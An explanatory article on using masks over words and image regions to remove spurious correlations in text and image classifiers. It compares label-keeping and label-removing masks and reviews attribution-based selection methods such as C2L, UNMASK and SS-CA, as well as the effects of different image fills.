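# Masking Words and Image Regions to Remove Spurious Correlations

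## What a spurious correlation is and what masking does to it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the correct label that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere, because the feature does not determine the label. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may learn to associate a famous director's name with praise. A program that recognises birds may learn to associate some species with water in the background. Both will score well as long as the pattern holds. One remedy is masking, which replaces the name with a placeholder word, or the water with a patch of plain colour, before the model is trained on the data. Researchers also use masking as a test, comparing a model's output before and after they hide part of the input.

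The one-line review "This Spielberg film was wonderful" adapts an example from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), which observes that "Spielberg" is correlated with positive reviews because many of Steven Spielberg's films have received them, though the name itself conveys no praise. All else being equal, one would expect "wonderful" to help determine the label. The decisive content of an input is the words or image regions that determine its correct label, and the irrelevant content is those that could change without changing that label. "Spielberg" is irrelevant here because the review would stay positive with another director's name, whereas "wonderful" is decisive because the review would no longer be positive if "dreadful" replaced it.

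### Why a classifier uses the name

An invented data set shows what a classifier gains from the name. Suppose there are 200 reviews, half of them naming Spielberg:

| Invented reviews | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Spielberg | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not name Spielberg | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A classifier that ignores the text can only guess, and gets about 100 reviews right. One that answers "positive" whenever a review contains "Spielberg", and "negative" otherwise, gets 160 right using only the name. The name also helps a classifier that can detect opinions. Suppose it correctly classifies 120 reviews by their praise or blame but can't interpret the other 80, which are sarcastic or oddly phrased and divide in the same proportions as the whole set. If it guesses on those 80, it gets 40 of them right, for a total of 160. If it uses the name, it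 gets 64 of them right, for a total of 184. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, so the model learns to put weight on the name.

Real classifiers do the same. *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (Wang, Shu and Culotta, 2021) reports the weights that a simple word-based classifier learned from film reviews. In the sentence "the film directed by Spielberg is incredibly interesting", "Spielberg" had a weight of 0.712 and "interesting" only 0.576.

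The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives several reasons for this. The training data supply inputs and labels but no account of how to get from one to the other. The spurious cue may be easier to learn, or less noisy, than the decisive content. A very large model can also rely on the cue and memorise the training examples that break the pattern. The invented set has 40 of these, the 20 unfavourable reviews that name Spielberg and the 20 favourable reviews that do not. Wang and Culotta call such examples the minority group. The name-only rule gets all of them wrong, which cannot be seen from its overall score of 80%.

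An ordinary test won't reveal the spurious correlation either, because it measures in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. In those examples the name still splits 80 to 20, so the rule still scores 80%. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples unlike the training data. If Spielberg makes a bad film and only 20 of the next 100 reviews naming him are positive, the rule gets only 20 of them right. But accuracy can also drop for other reasons. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) trained a language model on reviews of films, products or hotels and tested it on tweets. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell by 0.271 on average. They suspect cues peculiar to the training domain, but tweets also differ from reviews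 in length and spelling, so the drop alone does not identify a spurious correlation.

Masking the name in all 200 invented reviews merges the table's two rows into one, with 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. The name then no longer helps anyone guess the label, as long as the placeholder doesn't reveal which reviews contained it. The correct labels stay the same, but the classifier loses a cue that worked on 160 of the reviews. Wang and Culotta saw both effects when they removed likely spurious words from a classifier's vocabulary. Performance on the minority group rose by up to 20% on film reviews and up to 30% on book reviews, while performance on the examples that fitted the pattern fell by about 20%.

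### What makes a correlation spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when no causal link underlies it. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. A model that predicted tides from brightness might still do fairly well. Bell and Wang surveyed machine-learning papers and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it would not generalise, a person would not use it, or it did harm.

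The strength of a correlation does not determine whether it is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, but this cannot be true of the training data, where the attribute does predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* allows for spurious correlations that are perfect. Even if all 100 invented reviews naming Spielberg were positive, his name would still not be praise.

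A purely statistical definition has the opposite problem, because it also includes correlations that are not spurious. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a spurious correlation as a pair of label y and attribute a for which P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. For "Spielberg" in the invented set, the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so the name qualifies, but so would "wonderful". The formula can't distinguish spurious correlations from others, so the system uses a language model to propose surface patterns that the task does not logically require.

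Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. In the standard image example, a model sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The water is irrelevant if the model is meant to go by the bird, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if it is meant to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water becomes decisive and the plumage irrelevant. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water, so pictures from other photographers would probably show just as much of it. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection, and adding pictures from other photographers would weaken the correlation.

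A model does not necessarily rely on every correlation in its training data. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava edited such cues out of sentences and checked whether the models' predictions changed. Of ten candidate cues, the language model BERT relied on nine and the related model RoBERTa on six. On sentiment classification, the same procedure found no cues that the models relied on. The Spielberg example comes from classifiers that add up word weights, so it is a poor guide to how heavily larger pretrained models depend on directors' names.

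### Label-keeping and label-removing masks

A label-keeping mask covers content that is irrelevant to the label. "This [MASK] film was wonderful" is still a positive review, and a photograph of a duck with the lake painted grey still shows a waterbird. A label-removing mask covers the content that determines the label. "This Spielberg film was [MASK]" supports neither "positive" nor "negative", and a photograph with the duck painted out and the lake left in supports no answer about the bird. If a classifier still answers "positive" or "waterbird" with full confidence after the label-removing mask is applied, it is presumably relying on the name or the lake.

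The difference matters for training because the original label is still a fair target after a label-keeping mask but not after a label-removing mask. It is easy to miss because the literature calls both "counterfactual". A counterfactual input is a copy of a real input with one part changed, used to test what the model would do if that part were different. Under this definition, the label may or may not change. Wang and colleagues do change it. Their counterfactual of the Spielberg sentence replaces "interesting" with "boring". *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) requires a change in the model's predicted class, not in the correct label.

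Ravuru and Srivastava, by contrast, use "counterfactual" for edits that remove a surface cue and leave the label unchanged. Harkare and colleagues use it the same way. They mask the tokens that most influence a prediction, have a language model refill them, and keep the new text only if the classifier's prediction stays the same. This check is weaker than it looks because it depends on a classifier that may itself rely on spurious cues. A claim that "counterfactual" training helped is hard to interpret without knowing which content changed and whether the label changed with it.

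### How models take in text and images

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models, which learn by predicting words in a passage that have been replaced with the special token [MASK]. For each [MASK], the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the surrounding words. For example, both "wonderful" and "terrible" fit in "This Spielberg film was [MASK]". Fine-tuning such a model means training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews marked positive or negative.

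An image reaches a model as a grid of pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the grid and combines their responses layer by layer. It needs a value at every position, so hiding a region means replacing its pixels with other values. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and treats each patch much as a language model treats a token. It can accept an image with some patches left out.

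### Masking compared with editing

The main alternative to hiding content is to change it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to rewrite 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Unlike masking, which only removes content, rewriting can reverse an opinion by adding a word, as when one worker changed a "fantastic" world of Atlantis to one that was "supposed" to be fantastic.

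The rewritten reviews showed how much some classifiers had relied on irrelevant content. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half rewritten. The support vector machine (SVM) uses word frequencies, and the Bi-LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads text in sequence.

| Model | Training reviews | Original test reviews | Rewritten test reviews |
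|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | All original | 85.1 | 54.3 |
| SVM | Half rewritten | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | All original | 80.4 | 59.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | Half rewritten | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| BERT | All original | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| BERT | Half rewritten | 88.5 | 95.1 |

Some of the improvement may come from models learning the rewriters' habits, because BERT could tell original from rewritten reviews 77.3% of the time. Still, training on the mixed data also raised accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, none of which workers had rewritten.

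Kaushik and colleagues also tried something close to a label-removing mask. They took the training reviews, removed the passages that workers had edited, and kept the original labels. They then trained models on what was left and tested them on whole reviews. The remaining text was compatible with either label, but the SVM still reached 57.8% accuracy and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, so it carried some information about the label, at least for these simpler models. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than chance.

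Workers took about five minutes to rewrite each review and earned $0.65 for it, and the whole study, which included a second task, cost $10,778.14. Wang and Culotta (2020) automated the rewriting in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*. For each of the words with the largest weights in a trained classifier, their program looks for a very similar context with a different word in its place and the opposite label. A close enough match suggests that the word is decisive. The program then replaces decisive words with antonyms and reverses the label, so "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive review with "interesting" in place of "boring". "Free" had been a cue for negative reviews, but it now occurs in both classes, and its weight shrank from −1.41 to −0.919.

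Applied perfectly to the invented data set, this method would produce 400 reviews. Of the 200 that name Spielberg, 100 would be positive, so the name would remain in the reviews but no longer help predict whether they are positive. Masking achieves the same result by removing the name.

In practice the swaps were imperfect. On full-length film reviews, accuracy on human-rewritten test reviews rose from 61.5% to 74.4%, and to 85.7% when people supplied the list of decisive words. Accuracy on the original test reviews fell from 81.6% to 74.2%, or to 77.3% with the supplied list. Wang and Culotta attribute the loss to the weakened spurious cues, which had been useful on that test set. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because training on human rewrites did not lower accuracy on the original reviews (81.8%). Clumsy antonyms probably caused part of the loss.

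Masking is often the first step of an edit, after which a model fills in what was masked. *TIGTEC* (2023), a method for generating counterfactual text, masks important words and uses a masked language model to propose replacements. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) has a large language model fill the gaps in a film review so that the review's overall sentiment reverses.

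Images are harder to edit. Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, swapped one noun in a caption, so that a child held a toy instead of a remote control, and had an image generator draw both versions with as few other differences as possible. They generated 2.45 million candidate pairs and kept 17,410. People matched 73% of the finished images to the right caption. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, describe a further problem for editors trained on the biased data. The more strongly two attributes are correlated in the training images, the harder it is to generate one without the other, and strong correlations are also where edited images are most needed.

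Masking needs no antonym, no image generator and no decision about what should replace the lake behind the duck. But in the definition that Reddy and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a counterfactual gives the altered attribute a new value, such as land instead of water, and a mask gives it none. The masked input is therefore not a state of the world that could have occurred. Masked text is sometimes still realistic, since deleting "Spielberg" leaves "This film was wonderful", which somebody might well write. But a camera would not produce a photograph of a duck in front of a flat grey shape. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be the loss of the lake or the presence of the grey shape. A systematic shift caused by the mask itself, here the grey shape, is called missingness bias.

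## Choosing which words or image regions to mask

To mask the name or the lake, a researcher has to judge whether it is decisive or irrelevant, which is hard in both text and images. The researcher also has to find it. This is easy in text, where a program can search for "Spielberg", but in a photograph a person or a model has to trace the lake's outline.

### People, segmentation models and name recognisers

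People can mark decisive content by drawing a box around an object or by highlighting the words that justify a label, known as a rationale. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) tested whether rationales separate decisive words from irrelevant ones. A support vector machine trained on 1,700 film reviews scored 87.8% on other film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews of businesses. When the researchers replaced the rationales with random words, accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and by about 29 on Yelp, to roughly chance. The remaining words evidently still helped to predict the labels of film reviews, but not of Yelp reviews. When they replaced the other words instead, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews and rose by 1.5 on Yelp. They did not find this pattern when they used a model's attention weights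 to choose the words.

The same paper uses a simple model to show why selection mistakes can do harm. A label y depends on a decisive feature x₁ and not on an irrelevant feature x₂, but the two features are correlated because they share a hidden cause. Linear regression gives x₂ no weight if x₁ is measured exactly, but when the measurement is noisy, x₂ helps estimate the true value of x₁ and so gains weight. With every coefficient and variance set to 1, for example, the noise changes the weights on x₁ and x₂ from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.2. A label-keeping mask that accidentally covers decisive words probably acts like this noise, making the model rely more on spurious cues.

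Segmentation models, which divide an image into objects and background, can do much of the tracing instead of people. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) uses one called GroundedSAM, which takes a written description of what to outline. On 12,419 images, its masks had an average overlap of 0.93 with the data set's own outlines, measured as the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. But the foreground can contain distracting items. The prompt included the words "foreground objects" so that items such as a bucket would count as foreground, which means a mask over the background would leave them visible.

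*From Attribution to Action* (2025) argues that general-purpose segmentation is a poor guide because it isn't tuned to the classification task. When the researchers blurred everything outside the mask, all five classifiers were more accurate with masks from a model trained for the task than with masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM). This doesn't prove that the trained masks excluded spurious cues better. If water predicts the label in the test images, for example, a mask that leaves some water visible will also raise accuracy.

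For text, the closest equivalent is named-entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations. Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, used it to train a classifier that sorts social media posts about disasters by the kind of information they contain. A classifier trained on posts about floods in Jakarta may learn to use the city's name or the hashtag #JakartaFlood, neither of which will help with the next disaster. During training, the researchers therefore replaced each name, hashtag and number in a post with [MASK] with a probability of 50%. Removing this step from their full system lowered its F1 score by 0.2 to 0.8 points on three data sets. A simpler masking method, used on its own, improved on ordinary BERT by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

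These gains required someone to decide in advance that names, hashtags and numbers are irrelevant. That is doubtful for numbers, since a casualty count may be what makes a post a report of casualties. Seeberger and colleagues also warn that recognition systems make errors and that the right types of word to mask may differ in other tasks.

### Attribution scores

An attribution score estimates how much a word or region contributed to a model's output, so nobody has to guess the cue beforehand. Attention scores use the weights a transformer applies when combining information from different tokens. Class activation maps, the best known of which is Grad-CAM, combine an image model's internal responses into a coarse heat map of the areas that supported a class. Gradient scores measure how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in the numbers representing a word or pixel.

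Choi, Jeong and colleagues, in *C2L* (2022), define the gradient score of the word at position i as

gᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ L(x, y)‖₂

where L is the classifier's loss (its error on text x with correct label y), ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i, meaning the list of numbers that represents the token there, and ‖·‖₂ is the length of the resulting vector.

The film-review classifier described earlier, with weights of 0.712 for "Spielberg" and 0.576 for "interesting", gives a small example. Suppose that the other words in a positive review have no weight and that each word is represented by a single number, equal to 1 when the word is present:

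- The total is 0.712 + 0.576 = 1.288.
- The logistic function turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.288) = 0.784 that the review is positive.
- For a positive review, the loss is −log 0.784, and the size of its gradient for each word is (1 − 0.784) times the word's weight.
- "Spielberg" therefore scores 0.154 and "interesting" 0.124.

To rank words across a data set, Choi and colleagues average a word's scores within each text and add up these averages over all the texts that contain it. The sum favours common words. A name that scores 0.15 in each of 100 reviews totals 15, while an adjective that scores 0.5 in each of ten reviews totals 5.

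Image scores are first assigned to individual pixels, which are too small to be useful units for masking. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines the scores within named segments, such as "sky" or "grass", and tabulates the results over many images. Using many images helps partly because a single explanation may not reveal a shortcut, even if the model relies on it consistently.

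### Why a high score is ambiguous

The score of 0.154 for "Spielberg" correctly shows that the name influences the classifier more than "interesting" does, but it doesn't show whether the name should. A high score shows at most what the model uses, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it. C2L and CSS (a method for answering questions about images) treat high-scoring content as decisive, while MaskTune, an image method, and the attribution-guided masking of Harkare and colleagues treat it as potentially spurious.

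Wrongly assuming that the highest-scoring word is decisive, or that it is spurious, can strengthen the spurious correlation. If a classifier relies on "Spielberg" and a researcher assumes that the highest-scoring word is decisive, they mask the name and train the model to treat the result as having lost its label, which teaches the model that the name matters. If the classifier relies on "wonderful" and the researcher assumes that the highest-scoring word is spurious, they mask "wonderful" and keep the positive label, which leaves the name as the only cue in "This Spielberg film was [MASK]". Assuming that the word is decisive is safest when the model is already unbiased, and assuming that it is spurious is safest when the model is badly biased, but a researcher usually doesn't know which is the case.

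A high score may not show what the model has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using three versions of the training data. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on no images in the third. The networks trained on the first version clearly learned to use the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the animal. AUC measures how well a model separates the classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

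The researchers then applied five attribution methods. When a test image had the watermark, the marked area received about twice the average importance, whichever data the network was trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. When the first two training sets were compared, whether the watermark had predicted the class explained at most 3% of the variation. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with bright pixels stored as low numbers, two of the methods assigned less importance to the area when it had the watermark than when it didn't.

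Some of the high scores may still be accurate. The AUC of networks that had never seen a watermark fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so the watermark did affect their output. But the scores could not distinguish a cue the network had learned from a mark that merely disturbed its output. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM or attention, but it gives good reason to check them too before using them to choose masks.

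A score also can't highlight a feature that is missing from the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch added to the training images, so it misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, and masking the highlighted area would have hidden the animal. This problem affects exactly the examples that break the spurious pattern.

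### C2L: checking candidates with several substitutes

C2L (Causally Contrastive Learning) checks a high-scoring word before treating it as decisive. Choi and colleagues start with the highest-scoring word in a text and use BERT to suggest four replacements. They do not train this copy of BERT on the task's data, so it should not share the data's biases. They also mask the original word only partly, by averaging its embedding with that of [MASK], so that the replacements reflect both the word's meaning and its context.

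The classifier then labels the four new sentences. If it labels two positive and two negative, Choi and colleagues accept the word as decisive. Otherwise, they try the next word until one passes. They use four replacements because a biased classifier may mislabel any one sentence. In "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", the gradient score alone selected "celebrity", while the full procedure selected "not".

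Two masked copies of each text are then used for training. The copy x⁻ has a label-removing mask over the decisive word, and the copy x⁺ has a label-keeping mask over some other word. The contrastive loss is

L_c = max(0, 1 + d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻))

where d is the distance between BERT's internal representations of two texts. If x⁺ is 0.4 away from the original and x⁻ is 0.9 away, the loss is 1 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. It reaches zero once x⁻ is at least 1 unit further away than x⁺. The model therefore learns to respond strongly to the loss of the decisive word and weakly to the loss of another. The total loss is L_task + λL_c, where L_task is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the balance between them (0.7 for the IMDb film reviews).

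To test the method, the researchers trained on 1,700 original IMDb reviews and measured accuracy on both original reviews and the human-rewritten ones described earlier. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over three training runs, in percent.

| Training method | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 90.6 ± 2.1 | 89.3 ± 2.0 |
| Mask the word with the highest attention score | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 90.5 ± 2.8 |
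| Mask the word with the highest gradient score | 90.9 ± 1.2 | 91.9 ± 0.2 |
| Gradient score, checked with one substitute | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 90.9 ± 0.7 |
| C2L | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 92.6 ± 1.3 |

These results do not show that the check helps. C2L beat gradient masking without the check by 0.7 points on the revised reviews, which is less than one standard error of the difference. C2L improved on ordinary BERT by 3.3 points, and gradient masking alone improved on it by 2.6. Even the 3.3-point gain is only about 2.4 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 5% level with three runs per method.

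The evidence is better for transfer between domains. When the researchers trained models on food reviews and tested them on short film reviews, C2L scored 77.5 ± 0.2, compared with 72.9 ± 1.6 for gradient masking and 74.4 ± 1.5 for ordinary BERT. C2L had the highest or joint-highest score in all eight transfer tests, though some margins were small.

The check relies on the classifier's predictions for the four sentences, but that classifier may itself have learned spurious correlations. If it has learned to associate some directors with praise and others with criticism, replacing "Spielberg" with four other names could split the predictions evenly, and the check would wrongly treat the name as decisive. The check could also wrongly reject a decisive word. BERT might replace "wonderful" with "great", "excellent", "lovely" and "good", and all four predictions would be the same. The procedure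 also adds about five hours to training on one data set of short reviews.

### UNMASK: proposing patterns and verifying them

For UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava started with patterns rather than scores. They had the language model GPT-4o propose spurious patterns from batches of unlabelled examples. Each pattern came with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any input, for example by checking the second sentence for "no", "not" or "never". On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, this produced 625 candidates from 5,000 examples. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

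Ravuru and Srivastava next used Fisher's exact test, corrected for the large number of tests, to find patterns associated with a particular label. A pattern had to pass on one part of the data and again on a held-out 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 each time. They filtered and merged the patterns that passed and kept the ten with the best scores. They then looked at examples where a pattern was present but its usual label was wrong. If a model still gave that label more often than it did when the pattern was absent, it was probably using the pattern.

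To confirm this, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python code verified that the pattern was gone, and a second language model labelled the new pair without being told the intended answer. In one example, the first sentence says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the second contradicts it using the words "neither" and "no one". The edit replaced these words with "cannot" and "unknown", and the two sentences still contradict each other. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from two data sets and judged that 94 had kept their label.

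A pattern counted as verified if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with p < 0.01 in a paired test. The table shows five of the ten MNLI patterns. The premise is the first sentence of each pair and the hypothesis is the second.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
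| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

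Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a model may ignore even a strong correlation, but the evidence is weak. Removing the pattern had nearly as large an effect as removing negation words. The test used only 27 edited pairs and, by the paper's own estimate, had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

A program then uses the verified patterns to rebalance the training data. For each pattern, it sorts the examples by label and by whether the pattern is present, then samples equal numbers from each group. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the model's final layer on this balanced sample. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight demographic groups. BERT's accuracy on the worst of these 16 groups rose from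 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that relied on hand-labelled groups.

On MNLI, the largest gain came from a different method, which trains BERT alongside a small model that receives only the cues as input, so that learning the cues does less to reduce BERT's training loss. This raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set in which many sentence pairs share words without one sentence following from the other. With a related method on CivilComments, the UNMASK patterns reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, while a simple list of the ten words most associated with a label reached 69.3%.

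The edits show what a model uses more convincingly than an attribution score does, but the judgement that a pattern is spurious still comes largely from a language model. On film reviews, where no cue passed verification, GPT-4o had proposed decisive words such as "superb" and "stupid". Removing them probably had little effect because a review edited to stay positive still contains other praise. None of the candidates was a director's name, so the experiment doesn't show whether BERT relies on names. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot". It passed verification, although insults are surely relevant to whether a comment is toxic.

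### SS-CA: the smallest regions that change the answer

For images, *Did Models Sufficient Learn?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation (SS-CA), which looks for a small set of regions whose removal changes the model's prediction. SS-CA divides the image into regions and takes the model's second choice as the target. If a photograph shows a robin and the model's second choice is "heron", SS-CA looks for regions whose removal changes the prediction from "robin" to "heron".

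The search adds one region at a time, choosing whichever most increases the following score for the selected set S:

F(S) = λ₁·[heron without S] + λ₁·(1 − [heron from S alone]) + λ₂·(1 − [robin without S]) + λ₂·[robin from S alone]

Each bracket is the model's confidence in that bird, given either the image with S hidden or S alone, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Suppose both weights are 1. Hiding the robin's breast gives 0.6 for heron and 0.3 for robin, while the breast alone gives 0.1 for heron and 0.7 for robin. The score is 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.9. Hiding a branch gives 0.2 for heron and 0.7 for robin, while the branch alone gives 0.2 for each bird. Its score is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5, so the search adds the breast to the set first. The search stops when confidence in "heron" passes a threshold or the set reaches its maximum size. Because it never undoes a choice, it may miss the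 smallest possible set.

Chen and colleagues then replace the selected regions with background from another image and keep the label "robin". C2L does the opposite with content that changes a prediction. Chen and colleagues argue that people can still recognise the object, so the model should learn to use the evidence that remains. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the selected region was spurious or decisive, as long as enough of the bird is left. They describe the regions both as "shortcuts" and as the object's "core causal features". The method does not check how much of the object remains, so a large mask could hide the whole bird and leave a false label.

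The researchers tested the method with CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and captions, on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 89.5% to 91.1% on the photographs and from 60.9% to 62.6% on artistic renditions of objects. Choosing regions with ordinary Grad-CAM gave 90.0% on the photographs. A version of Grad-CAM adapted to look for changes in the prediction gave 89.1%, slightly worse than no masking. Chen and colleagues conclude that choosing regions poorly can mislead the model. That is plausible, but the drop was less than half a point, and they report averages over several runs without the spread.

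### Words and regions as units

A word has exact boundaries, so a program can mask "Spielberg" without changing the words around it, but a word's contribution to the meaning is harder to isolate. In the sentence about celebrity cameos, "not" is decisive only because of the words that follow it. In the example from Nepal, the edit had to change both sentences to remove the patterns. Some of the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava verified have no location in the text. For example, when the pattern is that the hypothesis is 1.5 times as long as the premise, there is no particular word to mask.

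Nearby text can also reveal a masked word. Choi and colleagues noticed this when they masked a word in "some men are [MASK] a sport", which was paired with a sentence about men "playing" soccer. BERT tended to copy "playing" from the other sentence, so the substitutes varied too little. The researchers solved this by removing the other sentence while BERT generated replacements and restoring it before the classifier made its predictions.

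In images, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as one thing. SAM returns many fragments and overlapping parts when used without a prompt. *SAILS* (2026), a method for learning new object categories, combines them by discarding any mask that covers 90% or more of the image, then adding the rest from largest to smallest. Size is a reasonable clue to what is a whole object, but it doesn't identify the content that determines the label, since the largest segment in a photograph of a duck may well be the lake.

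A slightly misplaced outline leaves a rim of feathers in the background or a rim of water around the bird. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) addresses this with two masks that use different thresholds, one to keep background out of the cut-out object and the other to keep traces of the object out of the background.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for photographs of dogs. The procedure accepts an outline only if two segmentation models agree on it, and widens the outline by five pixels before removing the dog from its background. It also excludes images in which the frame cuts off much of the dog or the outline falls into several large pieces. This would probably exclude a dog behind a fence, so results from these images apply mainly to animals in plain view.

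## What fills a masked image region and how models respond

After a researcher outlines the lake behind the duck, they have to fill the outlined area with something else. This fill hides the lake to some degree and usually adds something that wasn't in the photograph.

### What each fill leaves in the image

| Fill | What remains of the lake | What the fill adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Its outline | A dark, flat shape with sharp edges |
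| Mean colour | Its outline | A flat shape, usually greyish, with softer edges |
| Random noise | Its outline | A speckled texture |
| Blur | Its colours and large shapes | An out-of-focus area |
| Generated content | Possibly the lake itself, redrawn | New scenery |
| Dropped patches (transformers only) | The positions of the missing patches | No new pixels |

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how the choice of fill affects measures of explanation quality. It uses eleven simple fills, including a random colour, the image's own average colour and the region's own pixels in shuffled order. *IBO* (2024), on microscope images of tissue, describes a fill that draws each pixel at random from the image's range of brightness values, which keeps the mix of light and dark but loses the arrangement.

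Black is especially popular because its pixel value is zero, which seems neutral. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the choice arbitrary when the mask covers only part of an image or the model adds constants to its inputs. Zero does mean that nothing is there in some data, such as maps of semiconductor wafers, where it marks the area outside the wafer. But a black region in a photograph looks like a black object. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) blacked out the birds in photographs of prairie grouse, and the network often classified the images as "black grouse".

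Blur has the opposite weakness, because it removes too little. Jain and colleagues heavily blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell what they showed. A classifier that relies on the lake could probably still detect it in a blurred background, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the lake didn't matter.

The choice of fill can change the result of a test. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares models on wafer maps by hiding the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. The transformer Swin-Tiny ranked in the middle when the hidden pixels were set to zero, but last when they were blurred. The paper suggests that blurring a small defect can leave enough of it visible for a classifier to stay confident, which penalises explanations that pick out the defect precisely.

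### Why a convolutional network cannot skip a region

A convolutional network needs a value at every position because, at the edge of a mask, its filters cover both visible and hidden pixels. For example, a filter might subtract each pixel from the one on its left. If a duck has a brightness of 0.7 and the lake to its right has a brightness of 0.5, the filter outputs 0.2 where they meet. If black replaces the lake, the output rises to 0.7. Later layers combine such responses into corners, grids and larger shapes, so the network may detect an object made of mask edges.

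Ignoring every filter position that touches the mask would remove another rim of the visible image at each layer, and Balasubramanian and Feizi note that the visible part could quickly shrink to nothing.

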